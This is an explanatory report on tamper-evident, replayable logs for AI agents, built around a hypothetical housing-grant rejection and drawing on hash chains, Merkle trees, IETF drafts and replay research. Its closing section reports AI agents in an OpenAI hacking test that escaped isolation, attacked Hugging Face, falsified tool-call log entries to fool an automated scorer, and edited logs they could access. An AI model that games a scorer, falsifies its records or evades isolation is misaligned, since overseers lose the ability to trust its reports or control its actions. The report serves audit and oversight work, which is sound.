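A signature protects the log against people who can edit it but don't have the signing key, such as a hacker or a database administrator. If the vendor's software signs each new hash, those people can recompute the chain but cannot sign the result.

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may get the key as well. In the late 1990s Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for this situation. After each entry, the machine computes a new key from the old one with a one-way function and erases the old one. The intruder finds only the current key, which can't be used to forge entries written before the break-in. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can use it to check the whole log. The design does not protect entries written after the break-in.

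A trusted timestamp adds a date that does not depend on the vendor's clock. The software sends the latest hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a token, a signed statement of the hash and the time. The authority never sees the log. If the vendor rebuilds the log eight months later, it can't get a token with the old date for the new version. But if only the vendor keeps the tokens, it can still delete the last few entries and their tokens.

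Publishing a hash closes that gap. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed chaining together the hashes of documents that many people submitted to a timestamping service, so that nobody could later insert a backdated one. Their *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* explains that security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. A newspaper is a good place for such a value, because anyone who wanted to rewrite the chain would also have to replace the printed copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and in 2018 its current hash appeared in the *New York Times*.

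The housing office could more simply print the latest hash on the rejection letter. The applicant, who has the most reason to keep it, could then use it to check whether anyone had changed the log up to the caseworker's approval. The hash would not cover the entry for sending the letter, which comes later. Every publication scheme has a similar gap, because the vendor can still change whatever it has logged since the last published hash.

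| What someone does to the log | Chain alone | Chain signed with a key they lack | Chain whose hash an outsider already holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry and leaves later hashes alone | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Edits an old entry and recomputes later hashes | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Deletes the most recent entries | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable, if the outsider's hash covers them |
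| Never logs an action | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

### Merkle trees

Chains are inefficient for long logs because a reader needs data on every later entry to check one entry against the final hash. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach calculated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed three kilobytes because it arranged the hashes as a tree.

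A Merkle tree begins with a hash of each log entry. The software hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the vendor supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes entry 3, hashes the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

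Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 hashes, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes. A vendor that serves many cities could therefore give the applicant one entry and its proof, and the applicant could check the entry against the published root without seeing anyone else's case.

An inclusion proof does not stop the vendor from rewriting old entries and publishing a new root each day. Crosby and Wallach's tree therefore also provides short proofs that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. A reader who has yesterday's root can ask for such a proof.

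Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree. Google engineers developed it after attackers obtained false certificates for well-known websites in 2011. A certificate is a statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. As *Where Trust Bottoms Out* explains, a public log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it to a Merkle tree within a fixed time, and modern browsers require several such promises before they trust the certificate. This makes it harder for a false certificate to go unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent anyone from issuing or using one.

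The comparison with agents is weaker than it appears, because website owners have reason to watch the public logs for certificates they did not request. An applicant can check only their own entries, and will probably do so only after losing something. Someone else, such as an auditor or regulator, would have to request the daily proofs and compare the roots the vendor shows to different people.

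### The US rule for brokers

Financial regulators have long dealt with firms that might want to change the records they keep. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, how to preserve their records. From 1997, a firm that kept the required records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, firms may instead use a system that keeps a complete audit trail of every change and deletion, including when it was made and, where applicable, who made it.

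The second option also requires that the firm be able to recreate the original record after someone changes or deletes it. A hash chain can't do this, except perhaps for an entry short enough to guess. If someone deleted one of the agent's long contexts from the log, the chain would show the loss, but nobody could recover the text from its hash, so the person hearing the appeal still wouldn't know what the agent had read. The rule doesn't apply to a city housing office, but an office that adopts hash chains should also meet this requirement by keeping a second copy somewhere the vendor can't write to.

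### Proposals for AI systems

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses hash chains to record a model's history, from its training data to its use. Small programs attached to the training and deployment tools write events to the log, and managers add approvals and waivers to the same chain. An auditor could then see whether the housing office had approved the agent before or after the vendor changed its prompt. A company that won't share its log can publish a signed pointer to an entry and a few details that aren't sensitive, such as the model's version. Others can then confirm the link without reading the rest of the log.

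The paper includes signatures and outside anchoring, in which someone else holds a copy of the hash, as options. Its Python library has only the plain hash chain, stored in an ordinary file. This would reveal a careless edit, but not one made by a custodian who also recomputed the hashes.

In the draft *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a format for records of individual runs. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, and the closing record adds a "session hash" computed from all the hashes in the chain. Sharif recommends storing the session hash in a separate system that only accepts additions. He also suggests keeping a second copy of the log with someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, and comparing the two copies hourly or daily.

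Sharif's March 2026 version allowed the software to write a record after the action it described, so a log could comply with the format without proving that any check came first. For important actions by high-risk systems, the August version requires one record of the authorisation, written before the action, and another of the result. This would help to show that approval came before the rejection letter. But the software itself labels each record "before" or "after", so a reader who doubts the label needs an outside timestamp or another system's records.

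The draft allows an agent to write its own log at the two lowest of its five trust levels. At the higher levels, it recommends that an independent component write the log, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. Sharif argues that this component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That may be true of the software, but in the grant case the vendor would probably run both the gateway and the agent, and the vendor has a strong incentive to omit or alter entries. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a rival proposal, has the same weakness, because the log's operator signs the entries and could forge them even though the agent could not. In *The EMILIA Protocol*, Schrock (2026) starts from the harder case, in which the person relying on the record may trust neither of the organisations whose systems were involved.

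*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closest to solving this problem. In its design, each participant records its own part of the run. The user's side records instructions and approvals, the agent records its actions, and each outside service records the requests it receives. A shared identifier links the records. An independent auditing service signs them and registers them with a transparency log, which accepts only additions and returns a receipt for each one. In the grant case, the state agency's record would contain the income request as it arrived, even if the agent reported something different. The vendor could not change its own record of the request without contradicting the agency's.

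Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow for attestation, which is evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. They would not trust the agent at all, and they advise registering records with more than one transparency log if a single log might be compromised. But their design lets each agent's operator run its own store, which they acknowledge requires more trust in the operator.

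None of these proposals is a standard. *Agent Audit Trail*, *AGTP-LOG*, *The EMILIA Protocol* and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. A draft is valid for at most six months, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". Sharif's current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. Both are individual submissions, not the work of an IETF group.

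In May 2026 supporters from Ericsson, Microsoft and elsewhere used Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) to ask for a session to form such a group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Work on the kind of transparency log that the auditing architecture would use is further along. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe it in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The IETF published that document in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. It covers signed statements about digital supply chains in general, so it doesn't specify what an agent's log must contain. A housing office that wants any of this has to write the details into its contract, because it can't yet ask for a standard that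 covers them.

### Deleting the content and keeping its hash

A chain seems to conflict with privacy law, because deleting an entry breaks every check that depends on it. The usual solution is to keep personal information out of the chain. The vendor stores the agent's contexts and tool results in an ordinary database and puts only their hashes in the log. When the retention period ends, it deletes the text from the database without changing the log. Sharif makes this separation compulsory, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want formats to allow it. If a copy of a deleted context later turns up, anyone can check it by comparing its hash with the one in the log.

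This works well for long, unpredictable text but badly for an income figure. Someone could find the figure without reversing the hash, which Sharif maintains is impossible, by hashing every whole number below 1,000,000 until one matches. At Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, this would take at most ten seconds. If the state agency's reply contained little besides the figure, someone could still recover the figure after the vendor deleted the reply.

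The remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. The vendor stores the salt with the text and deletes them together. After that, guessing the text from its hash is hopeless, but nobody can check a surviving copy of the text without the salt. The housing office could give the applicant the salt along with a copy of the income figure. The applicant could then prove years later what the agent had received, even though the office and the vendor no longer held the information.

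Sometimes personal information gets into the chain anyway, for example in an error message. Sharif's format then replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, its time and the hash of the original. The next record still refers to that hash, so the checking software can skip the break. But a vendor could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing entry and give privacy as the reason. The reader would see that something was missing but couldn't tell whether the reason was true. Nothing in the chain covers the tombstone's text, so someone could also change the stated reason later. It would be safer to log each deletion as a new entry at the end of the chain, with the name of the person who approved it.

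Even hashes reveal some information. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a record discloses that an interaction took place at a certain time, and that shared identifiers let others follow a person's activity across services. If a household applies for help with repairs, the fact that it applied may itself be private.

### What a valid chain does not prove

Like a hash or signature on a single file, a chain protects whatever the software wrote, true or false. It also can't reveal an action that the software never logged, because the entries before and after the gap would still link correctly. The only good evidence of an omission is another party's record, such as the state agency's query log. Kühlewind and Birkholz build on this idea, but they acknowledge that their design fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. In a small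 procurement, the same vendor might supply the agent, the gateway and the auditing service, so it could falsify the record without the help of another company.

A valid signature shows only that someone used the key. If the vendor holds the key, it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Publishing the hash at once would stop the vendor from changing its account later, which helps because people often don't know at the time which facts will hurt them. But a vendor that notices the agent's mistake within the hour can still log a false version before publishing anything.

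A failed check also doesn't show what caused the failure. Sharif lists system crashes, damaged storage and deliberate tampering as possible causes of a broken chain, yet has the checking software flag every mismatch as tampering. The person hearing the appeal should ask what caused a break before drawing conclusions from it. If a server crashed that afternoon and other applications show the same gap, the vendor probably did nothing wrong.

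### Keys and formats age

Archivists object that a successful check applies only to the day someone runs it. A grant file may have to last for many years, and the keys, algorithms and formats the check depends on may not last that long.

The first problem is that if a thief steals the vendor's signing key five years from now, the thief can sign new entries with old dates. Without an independent timestamp, a reader can't tell these entries from genuine ones, so every signature the key ever made becomes doubtful. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would have a similar effect on the type of signature Sharif specifies, because it could work out the secret key from the public one.

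Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a once-common hash function. The forger has to prepare both files in advance, so the method can't produce a match for an existing file. But a vendor that wrote the file in question could have prepared a second version, which would worry a court.

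An archive can renew the proof before the old method fails. It uses a newer function to hash the log together with the old signatures and timestamps, then gets a new timestamp for the result. A later reader can then see that the old proof existed while it was still sound. The archive may have to do this more than once, each time before the current method fails. If it renews the proof too late, the new timestamp proves only that the log existed on the day of the renewal.

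Even if the cryptography is still secure, a harmless conversion to a new file format changes a record's hash, just as tampering does. The archive can keep the original file beside the readable one, but a person then has to vouch that the two have the same content. MacNeil's task force would accept a documented conversion of this kind. But the reader is then relying on the archive's staff and procedures again, and cryptography can show only that nobody has altered the staff's statement that the files match since they signed it.

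## How much must be captured to reconstruct a decision

Hashes and signatures protect only what is in the log, so someone still has to decide what goes into it. Some people hold that a decision counts as documented only if others can replay it by running the agent again from stored inputs and getting the same result. Others think a full account of inputs, actions and authority is enough, as it is for human officials. Appeals against caseworkers' decisions work reasonably well with a file and a few questions, even though nobody can replay those decisions.

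Engineers want replay because faults they can't reproduce are hard to fix. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, gives a typical complaint: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, want auditors of trading agents to find out whether the same inputs would produce the same trade. They would also accept an auditor's explanation, based on the records, of why a rerun came out differently. To pass their basic test, a record must include time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. The test doesn't mention replay. The best of the studies they reviewed recorded three of the five items.

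Nian and colleagues ask for less. An auditor can answer every question on their list without running the agent again.

The comparison with human officials is imperfect, though, because the person hearing an appeal can ask a caseworker whether she would have rejected an income of 38,000. The model has no memory of the run, so if someone asks it the same question eight months later, it produces new text. Rerunning the agent with an income of 38,000 is the closest substitute for asking, and it is the best reason to want replay.

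### Four aims and the fields they need

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four aims as one. Each row of this table also requires the fields in the rows above it.

| Aim | Additional fields | What it could settle in the grant case |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what the agent did | Each tool call with its inputs, result and errors; approvals; times and the clock that supplied them | Whether the lookup, the approval and the letter happened in that order |
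| Establish what the agent had before it | The exact context of every model call, with the standing prompt, tool definitions and tool results; the version of the income rule | Whether the agent received a wrong figure or misread a right one |
| Obtain the same output again | The exact model version; all settings; the hardware and software that ran the model | Whether this model produces the logged text from the logged context |
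| Test what the agent would have done on other facts | A working copy of the model; stand-ins for the tax database and case system | Whether the rejection depended on the income figure |

It matters which clock recorded each time, because the vendor's server and the office's case system may disagree by a minute or two. If the approval is stamped 14:09 on one clock and the rejection 14:08 on the other, nobody can tell which came first without knowing how far apart the clocks were.

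Tool definitions are the descriptions of available tools that the program sends to the model. If a definition describes a tax lookup as returning "current income" when it returns last year's income, the agent may misuse a correct figure.

The whole context can be hard to collect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that in tests of agents, the context is spread across the test, the program around the model and the model provider. In the grant case, the provider might add its own instructions, so even a perfect copy of what the vendor sent could omit some of what the model read.

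A log can also be wrong about settings and decisions. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed runs whose logs gave a setting as zero, although the program had never sent that setting to the provider. When the same program couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the log didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own choices. A housing office would want to know if its agent's program defaulted to "reject". The log should therefore contain the request as sent, the model's raw answer and the program's interpretation of that answer.

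### Why a rerun gives a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. A large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York"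 as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got results identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers gave, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

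The real cause was server load. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The agent's answer about one household can therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at the time.

Thinking Machines rewrote the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

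Small differences matter more for agents, because one changed word can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call changes the context for every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that runs of one coding agent typically diverged at the fifth token with normal settings. They still diverged at temperature zero, typically at the 56th token.

Outside data can also change after the original decision. If a tax database has been corrected, a rerun that queries it tests a different case. Khatchadourian therefore separates live reruns from controlled ones, which give the agent saved tool results.

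Model providers also update the models they host and eventually withdraw them. If the provider has withdrawn the model by the time of the appeal, the vendor's settings and contexts still describe the run, but nobody outside the provider can use them to repeat it.

### Where exact replay is possible

A vendor that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, can now use the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers added it to SGLang, a popular program for running models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode in a rival program. vLLM's mode is still in beta and may be slower than the default, but its developers have tested it on dozens of models. It can also repeat random draws if the log contains the seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

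The speed penalty seems to be shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers built batch invariance into its software with little overhead, and *Detent* (2026) reports nearly normal speed for a system that adds it to existing servers.

An exact rerun needs matching hardware and software as well as batch invariance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results after fixing the chip type, the software versions, the model's compressed number format and the number of chips sharing the work. A record meant for exact replay should include all of these details.

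Customers using a closed model can't control most of this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" for checking whether the provider's setup has changed, but promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Microsoft offers a similar feature on Azure and warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. The seed option may also be disappearing. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes it as deprecated in one interface and missing from a newer one, though a forum post is weak evidence of the company's plans.

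A rule that demanded exact replay would therefore exclude most closed models from work like the grant case, and it still wouldn't settle the main dispute. Suppose the state agency returned 38,000 and the vendor later changed the figure to 58,000. The vendor could run the model on the false context and log its answer, and an outsider's replay would then match. The agency's own log would reveal the change without anyone having to run the model.

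### What a matching decision proves

Two runs can reach the same decision in different words, and most people would look for this weaker match. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases three times through each of two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in July 2026. For each case, he calculated the share of the three runs that gave the most common decision. Among cases with complete records, this share averaged 95.1 per cent for Terra and 94.2 per cent for Sonnet.

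Those averages understate how many cases varied. A case in which one run in three disagrees still scores 67 per cent, so as many as 15 to 17 per cent of the cases may have included a different decision. Decisions on routine grant applications may vary less, because Khatchadourian wrote his cases to exercise particular branches of the task. Still, an applicant whose case could go either way has a legitimate complaint, and a single rerun would probably not reveal the variation.

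Agreement was much lower for the steps behind the decisions. Only 51.5 per cent of Terra's runs and 45.0 per cent of Sonnet's followed the most common sequence of tool calls, with matching inputs and results. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always passed the problem to a person. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry about 50 similar cases. A replay that compared only the decision and the tool names would have missed this difference.

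Agreement between repeated runs also doesn't show that their records are complete. In another experiment, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. The repeated runs still agreed perfectly because every record had the same gap. Comparing the records with a separate list, which the software made as each tool finished, exposed all 48 deletions. If a logging tool always drops approvals, repeated runs will still agree, but their records won't show who approved the rejection.

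Some products use "replay" for a process that never runs the model again. ActiveGraph, the system presented in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), saves every model and tool response. During replay, it looks up each request by its hash and returns the saved response. This can show that the program's later steps follow from the logged responses, and a strict mode detects steps that relied on something outside the log, such as the current time. But this kind of replay doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again, so a buyer should ask which kind a vendor offers.

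ActiveGraph's most useful feature for an appeal is the fork, which copies a run up to a chosen step and then continues it live with something changed. The vendor could fork the run just before the income reply, replace 58,000 with 38,000 and let the agent continue.

One fork would prove little, because the agent might have decided differently anyway. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent chooses one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73 per cent for three runs and about 43 per cent for eight. The vendor should therefore run each version many times. If the agent rejects 49 of 50 applications when the figure is 58,000 and two of 50 when it is 38,000, the figure clearly mattered. If it rejects 49 with either figure, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the old note.

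This test requires only the same model and a realistic setting, not identical output. But a forked agent may make requests that the original never made, so saved tool results won't cover them. Someone has to write rules for answering these requests, and the result is only as reliable as those rules. The vendor should run the test soon after a complaint, before the provider withdraws the model.

A full account is enough for most appeals. Replay is useful when an applicant alleges that an irrelevant or unlawful factor drove the decision, because the account can show that the factor was in the context but not what effect it had.

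### Links between the entries

A full account also has to show how its parts fit together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tests this with records of 44 runs by agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were linked and organised by stage, a language model found all the evidence requested, and the decisions behind all 44 runs could be replayed from saved proposals. When the same files were not organised, the model found 43.2 per cent of the evidence, and no run could be replayed.

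PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a general vocabulary for such links. It has three basic kinds of thing. An entity is a piece of data or a document, an activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with responsibility for an activity. Named relations join them into a provenance graph. Here is part of the grant case as a graph, starting from the letter and working backwards:

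| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection letter (entity) | was generated by | Sending the letter (activity) |
| Sending the letter | was informed by | The approval (activity) |
| The approval | was associated with | The caseworker (agent) |
| The approval | used | The draft on her screen (entity) |
| The draft | was generated by | Model call 38 (activity) |
| Model call 38 | used | Context 38 (entity) |
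| Context 38 | was derived from | The application, the income rule and the figure 58,000 (entities) |
| The figure 58,000 | was generated by | The tax lookup at 14:02 (activity) |
| The AI agent (agent) | acted on behalf of | The housing office (agent) |

The link in the last row matters because PROV, unlike the archivists' theory, lets software be responsible for an activity. With that link, the applicant can still find an organisation that answers for the decision.

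A reviewer can also follow the graph forwards, from an input to the decisions it influenced. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional trading agent that reads a forged headline, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares twice on later days. The links from the headline lead the reviewer to both purchases but not to an unrelated bond trade.

Even a complete graph can't replace the forked runs, though, because "used" means only that the model call took the context as input.

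*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents by adding classes for agents, tool uses and model calls. The graph links each model call to its prompt, to the model's name, provider and settings, and to the response, which it attributes to the agent. The software captures these links while the agent runs. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a planned system for 3D-printing metal parts, in which a model chooses the settings for each layer and one bad choice can lead to another. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

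*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system designed around what a reviewer wants to check. It keeps the raw records of a session, groups them into "evidence nodes", such as a command and its output, and groups those nodes into phases, such as inspection or validation. Links show what each step used, produced, informed or supported, and which check covered it. A reviewer can follow the links from the agent's claim that the income exceeds the limit back to the tax lookup, or see that the claim's only support is another sentence by the agent.

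In one example, a coding agent wrote a function that passed its tests, then noticed an unhandled case, fixed it and added another test. The finished code does not show this history, but the graph lets a reviewer see which test covered which behaviour.

LEDGER may miss a link or invent one, because a language model groups the records and adds the links above them. Only the bottom layer comes from fixed rules. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to audit and keep the raw records beside it. They give two worked examples but no error rate. In an appeal, the reader should use a "supports" link to find the tax reply, then rely on the reply itself. Logging the links during the run, as PROV-AGENT does, would be better still.

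### What it costs to store every context

Suppose the first context in the grant case has 5,000 tokens, and each call adds 2,000. The 40th context then has 5,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 83,000 tokens. Storing all 40 in full takes:

40 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 200,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,760,000 tokens

At four bytes per token, that is about 7 MB. Most of it is repetition, because each context contains the one before. If the vendor stores only the first context and each later addition, the record shrinks to 83,000 tokens, or about 0.33 MB. The vendor must save the answer to the last call separately, since no later context contains it.

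Either amount is small. An office with 10,000 applications a year would need about 70 GB to store full contexts, which fits on a laptop. Disk space is therefore not a good reason to discard them, though privacy may be. Storing only the additions matters more for long runs. With 400 calls and the same growth per call, full contexts would take about 646 MB and the additions about 3.2 MB.

The shortcut works only if the program never removes or changes anything already in the context. Many programs shorten a long context by deleting old tool results or replacing earlier text with a summary. Suppose the tax reply gave 58,000 as a provisional figure and a summary at call 20 dropped the word "provisional". Anyone who rebuilt context 38 from the additions alone would include the full reply and conclude that the agent had ignored a warning, when the warning was no longer in its context. The same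 problem arises if the program changes the standing prompt or tool definitions during the run, or returns to an earlier state after an error.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this with a record written whenever the program compresses the context, consolidates its memory or rolls back. The vendor could save the complete new context at each point and store additions in between. It should also log a hash of every full request, as ActiveGraph does. Forty SHA-256 hashes take only 1,280 bytes, and they let a reader confirm that a rebuilt context matches exactly what the vendor sent. If the provider edits the context on its own servers, though, the vendor may be unable to save the result.

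### A minimum record for the grant case

The record below covers the agent's inputs and actions. It also includes the model's version and settings, which take almost no space and help explain why a rerun differs. It leaves out the hardware details needed for exact replay, because a vendor that rents a closed model can't obtain them. The record doesn't depend on whether the model's written reasoning explains the decision, which is a separate question.

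| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case number and run identifier on every entry | Which household and which run does this concern? |
| Every tool call, with inputs, full result, errors and retries | What did the agent do, and was this its first attempt? |
| Time of each entry, and whose clock supplied it | Did the approval come before the rejection? |
| The tax reply as received, with the date of the agency's last update | Was the income figure wrong or out of date? |
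| First context, later additions, a full copy after any edit, and a hash of each request | What did the agent have before it at each step? |
| Standing prompt, tool definitions and income rule, in the versions used | Which instructions and rule applied that day? |
| Raw output of each model call, and the program's reading of it | Did the model choose rejection, or did the program supply it? |
| Model name and version, and the settings as sent | Is a later rerun a fair comparison? |
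| Approver's identity, and the exact text and figures on the screen | Who authorised the rejection, and what did that person know? |
| The office's decision to let this agent prepare rejections | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Links from the letter back to the approval, model call, context and tax reply | Which figure and which approval belong to this decision? |

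## Whether an agent's own account of itself is evidence

A log can have every field an appeal needs and still mislead its readers if the agent could influence its contents. An agent leaves two accounts of its work, a log of its actions and the reasoning it writes along the way. Most actions involve other systems, so there is usually something to compare the log with. The reasoning is much harder to check because nothing outside the model takes part in it.

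### Falsified entries in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

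OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on the company's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

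Agents falsified entries for their tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed some cases, and they can't rule out subtler falsification that left no sign. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. That share was about half in earlier counts that used looser criteria.

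The agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer they expected to read them. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check that they had used the specified flaw. In every case the investigators saw, an agent's reasoning about altering its transcript concerned this scorer, not people. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

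The investigators found little sign of agents hiding from human auditors, although a few did attach harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. This is only partly reassuring, because it is ordinary for a vendor to score logs automatically. If the vendor in the grant case trained its agent with a program that marks a run down when the log shows no income lookup before the rejection, the agent could get a good mark either by doing the lookup or by recording one it never did.

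### How good the investigators' evidence was

OpenAI selected the transcripts, mostly by searching for traces of the agents' message board. The company attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. Some doubt remained about the order of events. One falsification seemed to have happened before the message board existed, which they think was probably an error in the data or in their reading of it. A similar error could decide an appeal that depends on whether the approval came before the rejection.

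To find out how much was missing from their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Because most of these transcripts had small gaps, the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

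An auditor could copy this test by taking 100 of the agent's income queries at random from the state agency's log and looking for each one in the vendor's trace. If all 100 turn up, the trace is probably missing fewer than 3 per cent of such queries. Checking the vendor's hash chain would not give her this estimate.

The messages were less secure than the transcripts. By 19 July agents had gained enough access to make editing or deleting messages feasible, and OpenAI didn't copy them until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that anything important changed, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI had also erased an earlier set of messages on 6 July, when it replaced the system that held them.

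Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice errors in it. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

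OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or anything after 13 July.

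Given these limits, 7 per cent is a fair estimate of how often noticeable falsification happened in this group of agents. It doesn't apply to agents in general, because these agents were working on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and shared their methods with each other. A grant agent has much less opportunity to falsify its log, and probably less skill at doing so if the vendor uses a smaller model. Still, the investigation shows that current agents can falsify a log without anyone asking them to.

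### Capture points: who could have influenced an entry

The place in a system where a log entry is written is its capture point. The July attack allows a comparison of three.

Agents had access to some logs and often edited or deleted entries in them. This didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because separate software wrote those. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed an entry already in a transcript, though agents often tried. Many agents, including one that described the logs they could edit as "Not source of truth," had worked out that those logs were probably not the authoritative record.

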